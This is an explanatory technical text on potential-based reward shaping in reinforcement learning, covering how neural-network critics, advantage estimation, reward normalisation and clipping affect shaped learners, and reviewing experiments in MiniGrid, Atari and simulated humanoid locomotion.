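Policy invariance does not limit what an agent does before it converges. In the original L and R example, the shaped agent takes about 80 more episodes to discover that R is better and loses about 40 points of base reward as a result. If the agent is a physical robot, some of the losses may be irreversible.

Suppose A is the edge of a cliff, and choosing L ends in a fall with a base reward of −100. R still earns 1, and Φ(B) is now 0. Without shaping, a greedy learner that tries L first falls at most twice before it settles on R. If a designer mistakenly gives A a potential of 1,000, the learner falls seven times before the value of L drops below zero. With Φ(A) = −100, it falls once. All three learners have the same optimal policy, and the theorem applies equally to each.

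## Why neural-network learners can behave differently under shaping

A tabular learner stores a separate value for every state, so with enough visits it can correct each one, however misleading the potential. A neural network has far fewer parameters than most tasks have states, and an update in one state also changes its output in others. A misleading potential can therefore do lasting damage, and a good one can help in ways that it cannot help a tabular learner. The policy-invariance theorem still holds, but the result of training depends more on factors it does not cover.

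### What still holds

Shaping shifts every policy's expected return by the same amount, so the best policy within any set stays the best, even if the set excludes the optimal policy. The set might contain only the policies that a small network can represent, or only those that choose actions using part of the state.

Suppose an agent starts in state X or state Y with equal probability, cannot tell them apart, and makes one move before the episode ends. Left earns 3 in X, right earns 1 in Y, and the other two moves earn nothing. Always going left returns 1.5 on average, and always going right returns 0.5. If X has a potential of 10 and Y has 0, shaping subtracts 10 from every episode that starts in X. The averages become −3.5 and −4.5, so left is still better by 1, even though the potential depends on a difference that the agent cannot see.

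Khabibullaev and Dandekar prove the same thing in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* for an agent that sees only the squares around it, apart from a small remainder in episodes that reach the time limit.

*Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2022) measures how easily ε-greedy exploration finds a better policy. In the tabular case, this measure depends on the rewards only through the returns of policies. Shaping with a starting potential of zero leaves those returns unchanged, which suggests that it should not affect how efficiently the agent explores. The paper notes that this may seem surprising, given how well shaping has worked in practice. But a learner acts on estimates, not exact returns, and shaping can change those estimates a great deal.

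### A critic that cannot tell two states apart

Shaping changes the correct values from V to V − Φ, so a neural-network critic must learn a different function, which may be easier or harder to represent.

Take γ = 1 and a start state S. Action L earns no reward and leads to state A, which is worth 0.5. Action R earns 0.1 and leads to state B, which is worth 1. R is better, with a return of 1.1 against 0.5 for L. Suppose the critic has to give A and B the same value, as a network might if the two looked alike. If the agent visits both equally often, that value settles at the average, 0.75. Looking one step ahead, the learner estimates 0.75 for L and 0.1 + 0.75 = 0.85 for R. It picks R because the shared value cancels out and the two estimates differ only by the 0.1 reward.

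With Φ(A) = 2, Φ(B) = −2 and Φ(S) = 0, the correct shaped values are −1.5 for A and 3 for B. Their average is again 0.75, but the rewards on the first step are now 2 and −1.9.

| | L | R | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step estimate without shaping | 0.75 | 0.85 | R |
| One-step estimate with shaping | 2.75 | −1.15 | L |
| True return, with or without shaping | 0.5 | 1.1 | R |

More data makes the shared value more precise, but the estimate for L stays 3.9 above the estimate for R whatever that value is. If the agent always chooses L, the shared value falls to −1.5, which gives a correct estimate of 0.5 for L and an estimate of −3.4 for R. The learner's predictions then match everything it experiences, so it has no error to correct. Trying R occasionally would raise the shared value slightly, but this would raise both estimates equally.

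In the earlier table example, the same two potentials delayed the learner by a few tries, because each try corrected the value of the state it reached. Here, the learner cannot separate A from B, however many tries it makes.

### A fixed addition to the critic

A short calculation shows what shaping does to any critic. Let N(s) be the network's output. The error that drives each update is

r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γN(s') − N(s) = r + γ[N(s') + Φ(s')] − [N(s) + Φ(s)].

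The right-hand side is the error of an unshaped learner whose critic is N + Φ, where training can change N but not Φ. A table can eventually cancel Φ, which is why Wiewiora could treat a potential as a set of starting values, but a network may be unable to. In the example, the combined critic must assign A a value exactly 4 higher than B's, although A is really worth 0.5 less. The unshaped critic had to assign them equal values, which was also wrong but did less harm.

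The fixed part can also distinguish states that the network cannot. Suppose the 0.1 came on the way to A instead, so that L was worth 0.6 and R was worth 1. Without shaping, the learner would choose L because of the 0.1. With Φ(A) = 0.5 and Φ(B) = 1, the correct shaped value is 0 in both states, which a shared value can represent. The one-step estimates become 0.6 for L and 1 for R, and the learner picks R.

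The problem disappears if subtracting Φ from any function the critic can represent gives another function it can represent. Every unshaped critic then has a shaped counterpart that makes the same errors. The simplest way to ensure this is to subtract Φ from the network's output in the code. In the first example, the critic's values become w − 2 for A and w + 2 for B, where w is the part it learns. The one-step estimates are then 2 + (w − 2) = w for L and −1.9 + (w + 2) = w + 0.1 for R, the same as without shaping.

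But this makes the shaped learner identical to the unshaped one, so it also removes any benefit from shaping. Even a network that can represent V − Φ still has to learn it, and until it does, the potential affects the learner's choice of actions.

Shaping can make values harder for the critic to learn when the agent has a limited view. Suppose two places in a maze look the same and are worth the same to the agent, but have potentials of −0.9 and −0.2. Without shaping, the critic can value both correctly. With shaping, the correct values differ by 0.7, but a critic that relies on the view alone must give both places the same value, so its best estimate is off by 0.35 in each.

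### How the potential reaches the policy

Policy-gradient methods adjust the probabilities of actions directly, raising those of actions that turn out better than expected. One of the most common, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), also limits how far each update can change the policy. It usually judges actions by generalised advantage estimation, which adds up the critic's errors along a run:

δ₀ + γλδ₁ + (γλ)²δ₂ + …, with δₜ = rₜ + γN(sₜ₊₁) − N(sₜ).

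The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the estimate relies on rewards the agent has received. At λ = 0, the estimate uses one reward and the critic's prediction of the rest. At λ = 1, it uses the whole return, and the critic only provides a baseline. High values give noisier estimates, so designers usually choose a value in between.

In the example with a shared value, the estimated lead of R over L is 0.1 + 0.5λ without shaping and −3.9 + 4.5λ with the misleading potential.

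| Estimated lead of R over L | λ = 0 | λ = 0.8 | λ = 0.95 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without shaping | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.575 | 0.6 |
| With the misleading potential | −3.9 | −0.3 | 0.375 | 0.6 |

The potential reverses the choice when λ is below about 0.87. At 0.95 the learner favours the right action, but with a smaller lead.

The same formula shows how a potential can guide PPO at all. At the start of training, a critic's output is usually close to zero everywhere. The shaping terms then contribute

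−Φ(s₀) + γ(1 − λ)[Φ(s₁) + γλΦ(s₂) + (γλ)²Φ(s₃) + …].

The first term is the same for every action. The rest favours actions that lead to states with high potentials over the next few dozen steps. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, an action gains about 0.83 over another if the potentials of its later states are all 1 higher. At λ = 1 the rest is zero, so the potential does not guide the policy. For λ < 1, the guidance fades as the critic learns to output V − Φ, but some remains if the network cannot represent that function.

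### Normalised and clipped rewards

Training code often divides rewards by a running estimate of the standard deviation of returns, so that the same learning rate suits different tasks. Dividing R + F by a positive constant leaves the optimal policies unchanged, but it can shrink the base reward relative to training without shaping if shaping makes returns vary more. For example, if returns have a standard deviation of 0.25 without shaping and 1 with it, a goal reward of 1 becomes 4 without shaping and stays at 1 with it, so shaping makes the goal reward the learner receives a quarter as large.

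The divisor also changes during training. If it rose from 1 to 2 while the agent was in a state with potential 10, the agent would receive 10 on arriving and lose only 5 on leaving. Running estimates usually change much more slowly, so the error on any one step is small. Bahrpeyma suggests monitoring the task and shaping rewards separately and considering a separate normalisation for each.

Clipping the combined reward is more dangerous because it can make the agent earn more by circling. Suppose that γ = 1 and the environment gives no reward on a four-step loop. The potential rises by 1 on each of the first three steps and falls by 3 on the last, so the shaping terms add up to zero. If the code clips every reward to the range from −1 to 1, the total becomes 2 per lap.

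### Local optima

Policy-gradient methods improve a policy in small steps, so they can stop at a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves. Shaping subtracts the same constant from every policy's return, which leaves the exact gradient and every local optimum unchanged. A potential can therefore help an agent avoid a local optimum, or push it into one, only through errors in the estimated gradient.

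Suppose an agent can stop for a reward of 0.3, or move on to a second state where one action earns 1 and the other earns nothing. It moves on with probability p and then picks the right action with probability q, so its expected return is 0.3(1 − p) + pq. If q is 0.1, moving on earns 0.1 on average, which is less than the reward for stopping, so the gradient lowers p. The agent then visits the second state less often and has fewer chances to learn the right action there.

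Now suppose the second state has a potential of 5, with γ = 1 and λ = 0.95. With a new critic that outputs zero, the estimate for moving on is 5 + 0.95 × (0.1 − 5) = 0.345, compared with 0.095 without shaping. Because 0.345 exceeds the 0.3 for stopping, the agent moves on more often until the critic learns that the second state has a shaped value of −4.9. The estimate then returns to 0.1. The potential has helped if q has risen above 0.3 by then.

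A potential of −5 has the opposite effect. Even with q at 0.5, when moving on is clearly better, the new critic estimates its value as −5 + 0.95 × 5.5 = 0.225. The agent learns to stop, and once it rarely reaches the second state, the critic gets little data to correct the mistake.

### An experiment with 160 runs

Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested several of these effects with PPO in MiniGrid, a set of small grid tasks. The agent had to cross a 9-by-9 grid to the opposite corner through a single gap, which was in a wall in one task and in a line of lava in the other. Stepping into lava ended the episode with no reward. Reaching the goal gave a reward between 0.1 and 1, depending on speed. The layout changed every episode. The agent had no memory and saw only a 7-by-7 or 5-by-5 area.

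The experiment compared training without shaping to training with each of two potentials. Both potentials were the negative of the distance to the goal, scaled to −1 at the start. One used the straight-line distance, ignoring obstacles, and the other used the length of the shortest open path. The code that computed the potentials had access to the full map, which the agent never saw. Each condition had ten runs of 3 million steps, and the researchers pre-registered the main comparisons and statistical tests.

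The table gives the average success rate over all of training, without shaping rewards. The number in brackets is how many of the ten runs never learned, meaning that their final success rate was below 10 per cent.

| Task and view | No shaping | Straight line | Shortest path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lava, 7 by 7 | 0.56 (1) | 0.45 (3) | 0.84 (0) |
| Lava, 5 by 5 | 0.44 (2) | 0.45 (1) | 0.79 (0) |
| Wall, 7 by 7 | 0.89 (0) | 0.90 (0) | 0.88 (0) |
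| Wall, 5 by 5 | 0.94 (0) | 0.82 (0) | 0.65 (3) |

On the lava task, the shortest-path potential beat both the straight-line potential and no shaping with either view. After correction for multiple comparisons, its advantage over no shaping was clear with the small view (p = 0.007) and borderline with the large one (p = 0.0499). The straight-line potential made no detectable difference.

Early in training, unshaped agents failed on this task mostly by dying. Later they mostly ran out of time, and 88 per cent of the episodes that timed out ended before the agent had crossed the lava. The agents had learned to avoid lava without learning to find the gap. The shortest-path potential points through the gap, whereas the straight-line potential often points at the lava. With the large view, 23 per cent of all evaluation episodes under the straight-line potential timed out before the crossing, compared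 with 6 per cent under the shortest-path potential.

Other studies had already found that distances that account for obstacles work better than straight-line distances. In one study the paper cites, drones flying at 9 metres per second succeeded 44 per cent of the time with the first kind of distance and never with the second. But most of these studies did not use the exact potential form, so they could not show whether the distance or the form of the reward was responsible for the improvement.

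On the wall task with the small view, the straight-line potential lowered the average success rate by 0.12 (p = 0.002). This comparison was also pre-registered, so it is good evidence that a correctly implemented potential can slow a neural-network learner. The shortest-path potential did even worse on average, but its results varied so much that the difference was not significant.

#### The one-way bonus

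In another 20 runs, as in the bicycle experiment, the agent received a bonus whenever the straight-line potential rose and no penalty when it fell. None of the 20 agents learned either task, and in evaluation they looped in almost every episode.

Moving back and forth between two neighbouring squares takes six actions, including turns, and earns up to 0.118 per round trip. If the agent did this forever, the discounted total would be about 2.0, roughly as much as it could earn by reaching the goal. The bonus used the same distances as the straight-line potential, so the difference was due to the bonus's form.

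#### Early deaths

Both potentials led to more deaths in lava early in training.

| Share of the episodes in the first 500,000 steps that ended in lava | No shaping | Straight line | Shortest path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7-by-7 view | 23% | 53% | 29% |
| 5-by-5 view | 19% | 58% | 43% |

The zero terminal potential rewards a step into lava, but over the whole episode it gives dying no advantage. Early in training, the advantage estimate can still be higher for dying than for staying alive. With a new critic that outputs zero, an agent halfway to the goal gets an estimate of 0.5 for dying. If it stays alive at about the same distance, its later potentials make the estimate lower by 0.83 × 0.5, or about 0.42. This gap remains until the critic learns what the later steps are worth or the agent starts reaching the goal.

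The researchers tried to discourage this by lowering the straight-line potential of squares next to lava by 0.118. It did not help, and 56 per cent of early episodes ended in lava. Judging by the formula, this may be because a lower potential reduces the reward for approaching the lava but adds 0.118 to the reward for stepping in. It also penalises approaching the gap, which lies in the same line as the lava.

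#### Runs that never stopped looping

The three failed runs with the shortest-path potential are the hardest result to explain. All ten unshaped runs and the other seven shaped runs learned the same task. In the failed runs, almost every training episode timed out, and the agent looped in every evaluation episode.

The per-step part of the shaping reward seemed a likely cause, because it gives the agent a small positive reward for standing still when the potential is negative. In the failed runs, episodes that timed out received more undiscounted training reward (2.51 to 2.77) than those that reached the goal (2.11 to 2.14). To test this explanation, the researchers added 1 to the potential of every non-terminal square, which made the reward for standing still slightly negative. Two of ten new runs still never learned, and loops were no less common overall. The shift also weakened the signal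 from the goal, because the last step now had a large negative shaping reward.

The per-step part alone therefore does not explain the failures. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suggest that the critic may be unable to learn V − Φ from such a small view, or that normalisation changed the scale of the rewards, but they tested neither explanation. The failures could also be due to chance. If shaping had no effect, three failures among 20 runs would all occur in the shaped group about one time in ten.

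The researchers had also predicted that shaping would help more when the agent had a smaller view, because the potential would then supply more of the missing information. The pre-registered measure, the number of steps from the crossing to the goal, did not show this effect. In an exploratory comparison of success rates on the wall task, shaping helped less with the smaller view. That result would fit a critic that represents the potential poorly, but the researchers do not claim it as a finding.

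The study was also limited to two small tasks and a single PPO configuration, which the researchers did not tune for each condition. The results on deaths and loops were exploratory. The potentials also carried information from the full map, and the researchers did not test whether giving the critic that information directly would have worked just as well.

#### Shifted potentials in other networks

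Adding a constant to the potential matters much more in some tasks than in others. Müller and Kudenko tested several constants with a deep Q-network, which replaces the table in Q-learning with a neural network. In Mountain Car, where each step gives a reward of −1, agents solved the task reliably with only two of the constants, zero and −100. The best was −100, which is the return of an agent that never reaches the goal.

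In Cart Pole, the agent earns 1 for every step that it keeps a pole balanced on a cart. Lowering the potential by a large constant kept performance near zero. With a potential of about −100 everywhere, dropping the pole immediately earns a shaping reward of about 100, so the agent has to learn that staying upright is worth at least as much. Matching the constant to the learner's starting values is also harder with a network than with a table, because a network's value for a state can change before the agent has visited that state.

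### Using the learner's own estimates as the potential

*Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025) uses the learner's current estimate of the optimal value function V⋆ as the potential, since designers do not know V⋆ itself. The potential is ηV(s), where V(s) is the highest action value the learner currently gives in state s, and η sets the strength of the shaping. Because this potential adds no outside information, any benefit has to come from how the learner updates its estimates.

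For a tabular learner, they prove that learning converges if η lies between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ). The learner's values then settle at V⋆/(1 + η) and the potential at ηV⋆/(1 + η), which add up to V⋆. (The printed theorem omits the η in the second numerator, but the proof includes it.) With η = 2, two actions worth 10 and 9 would have shaped values of about 3.3 and 2.3 at such a solution. The gap between them is still 1, but it is now much larger relative to the values the network has to represent.

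Rearranging the update shows what else changes. The learner's error for an action with value Q is

r + γ(1 + η)V(s') − ηV(s) − Q = (1 + η)[r/(1 + η) + γV(s') − Q] + η[Q − V(s)].

The first part is an ordinary update with the reward divided by 1 + η and the learning rate multiplied by the same factor. The second part lowers the value of any action that already looks worse than the best one. This strengthens correct preferences but can also reinforce mistaken ones, which may be why large values of η did worse.

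With γ = 0.99, the convergence proof covers positive values of η only up to 0.005. In tests of a deep Q-network on 40 Atari games, the best value overall was about 2, some 400 times that limit. Negative values, most of which the proof covers, did worse than any positive value tested. The proof also does not cover neural networks at any value of η.

Adamczyk and colleagues ran each game five times at each of seven strengths, including zero. With the best nonzero strength for each game, scores rose by more than 10 per cent in 21 games and fell in 6. These counts favour the method because they compare the best of six settings with a single baseline. Even if the strength had no effect, the baseline would score highest in only about one game in seven, or roughly 6 out of 40. The rise in the median score across the games, from 45 to 60 per cent of human level, is more convincing.

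All the Atari runs used the same learning rate, so they do not show how much of the gain would have come from raising it alone. On continuous control tasks, the method improved learning on Pendulum, a simple balancing problem. It gave a small and uncertain gain on a simulated hopping robot and no significant gain on a humanoid. The method worked much better when the researchers computed the potential from the latest network instead of a slower-moving copy, although they had expected the copy to make learning more stable.

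### An earlier test on a running robot

*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Jeon, Heim and colleagues, 2023) compared potentials with ordinary bonuses on a larger problem. The researchers used PPO to train a simulated humanoid robot to run and turn at commanded speeds. The base reward covered speed, smoothness, effort and falls. Three shaping terms encouraged an upright body, a height of 0.60 metres, and symmetrical legs. They added these terms either as direct bonuses on every step or as potentials, and ran each version ten times.

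The potentials sped up learning only marginally, but the runs were more consistent. The variance of the final base return was 0.95 with potentials, 1.91 with direct bonuses and 2.03 without hints. Potentials were also much easier to tune, because performance changed far less than with direct bonuses when the researchers varied each hint's weight from a tenth to ten times its original value. With large direct bonuses, the robot satisfied the hints but ran less well.

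With direct bonuses, the robot's height averaged 0.596 metres, almost exactly the suggested height. With potentials, its height averaged 0.639 metres and it earned a higher base return.

The experiment does not strictly test the theorem, because Jeon and colleagues left the discount out of the shaping term after finding that including it made learning unstable. PPO still used γ = 0.99, so their shaping reward equaled a correct potential-based one plus a direct bonus of 0.01 × Φ(s') on every step. This bonus is small enough to explain why changing the weight did so little harm. Even at ten times the original weight, it is only a tenth of the bonus the agent would get if Φ(s') were added directly to the reward at the original weight.

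Agents trained without hints often ran with their legs turned inwards and fell in fast turns, and both kinds of hint corrected this. Within the available training time, agents trained with potentials learned a better policy than agents trained on the base reward alone. This could not have happened if every agent had reached the optimum of the base reward.

### Telling a learning fault from a reward fault

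When a shaped agent behaves badly, the designer needs to know whether to change the learner, the added rewards or the base reward. One test extends Knox and colleagues' comparison of two runs. The designer takes a run that does what the designer wants and the agent's own run from the same start, then computes each run's discounted return under the base reward and under the reward used in training.

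| The good run's base return | Its return under the training reward | Likely fault | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | Higher | The learner has not found the optimum | The MiniGrid runs that kept looping |
| Higher | Lower | An added reward, or the code for it, has changed the task | The one-way bonus on the four-state road |
| Lower | Lower | The base reward does not express the intended objective | The boat that circles in the lagoon |

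If the shaping is correct, the difference between the two runs is the same under both rewards, apart from any remainder left when a time limit ends a run. A different result suggests a mistake in the code. The designer has to compute both sums with the learner's own discount factor. In the failed MiniGrid runs, undiscounted totals would have made looping look like the better policy. If outcomes are random, the designer also has to average over many runs.

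Designers should compare trained agents on the base reward alone, as both the MiniGrid and humanoid studies did, because a larger potential can change the shaped return without improving behaviour.

An unshaped baseline with the same learner, the same training time and a similar amount of tuning shows whether the potential is responsible for a failure. If unshaped agents learn and shaped ones do not, as in part of the MiniGrid study, the base reward is probably not to blame. If both fail in the same way, the cause may be the base reward or a lack of exploration. For a potential that changes during training, Bahrpeyma recommends additional comparisons with the best fixed potential and with a version that stops changing. Without these comparisons, a gain attributed to the changes may come from shaping in general.

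Training with several potentials can reveal whether agents have fallen short of the optimum, because the potentials share the same optimal policies. If base returns differ consistently between potentials, at least some of the agents have not reached the optimum. The set should include a shifted potential and a deliberately misleading one, to show how much a bad hint would lower returns. Similar returns are weaker evidence that the agents have reached the optimum, since they could all be stuck at the same local optimum.

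Two changes to the learner can help locate the fault. Subtracting Φ from the critic's output removes the effect of shaping on the critic, if the code does not normalise or clip the rewards. If the problem then disappears, the critic was probably failing to represent the potential. Raising λ to 1 makes the policy rely less on the critic but makes the estimates noisier.

Every comparison needs enough runs to reveal occasional failures. If a potential makes 30 per cent of runs fail, there is about a 17 per cent chance that five runs will all succeed, and about a 3 per cent chance that ten will. If the failure rate is 10 per cent, it takes 29 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. The designer should also look at each run separately. On the small-view wall task, the shortest-path potential averaged 0.65, but three of its ten runs scored zero and the other seven averaged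 about 0.93.
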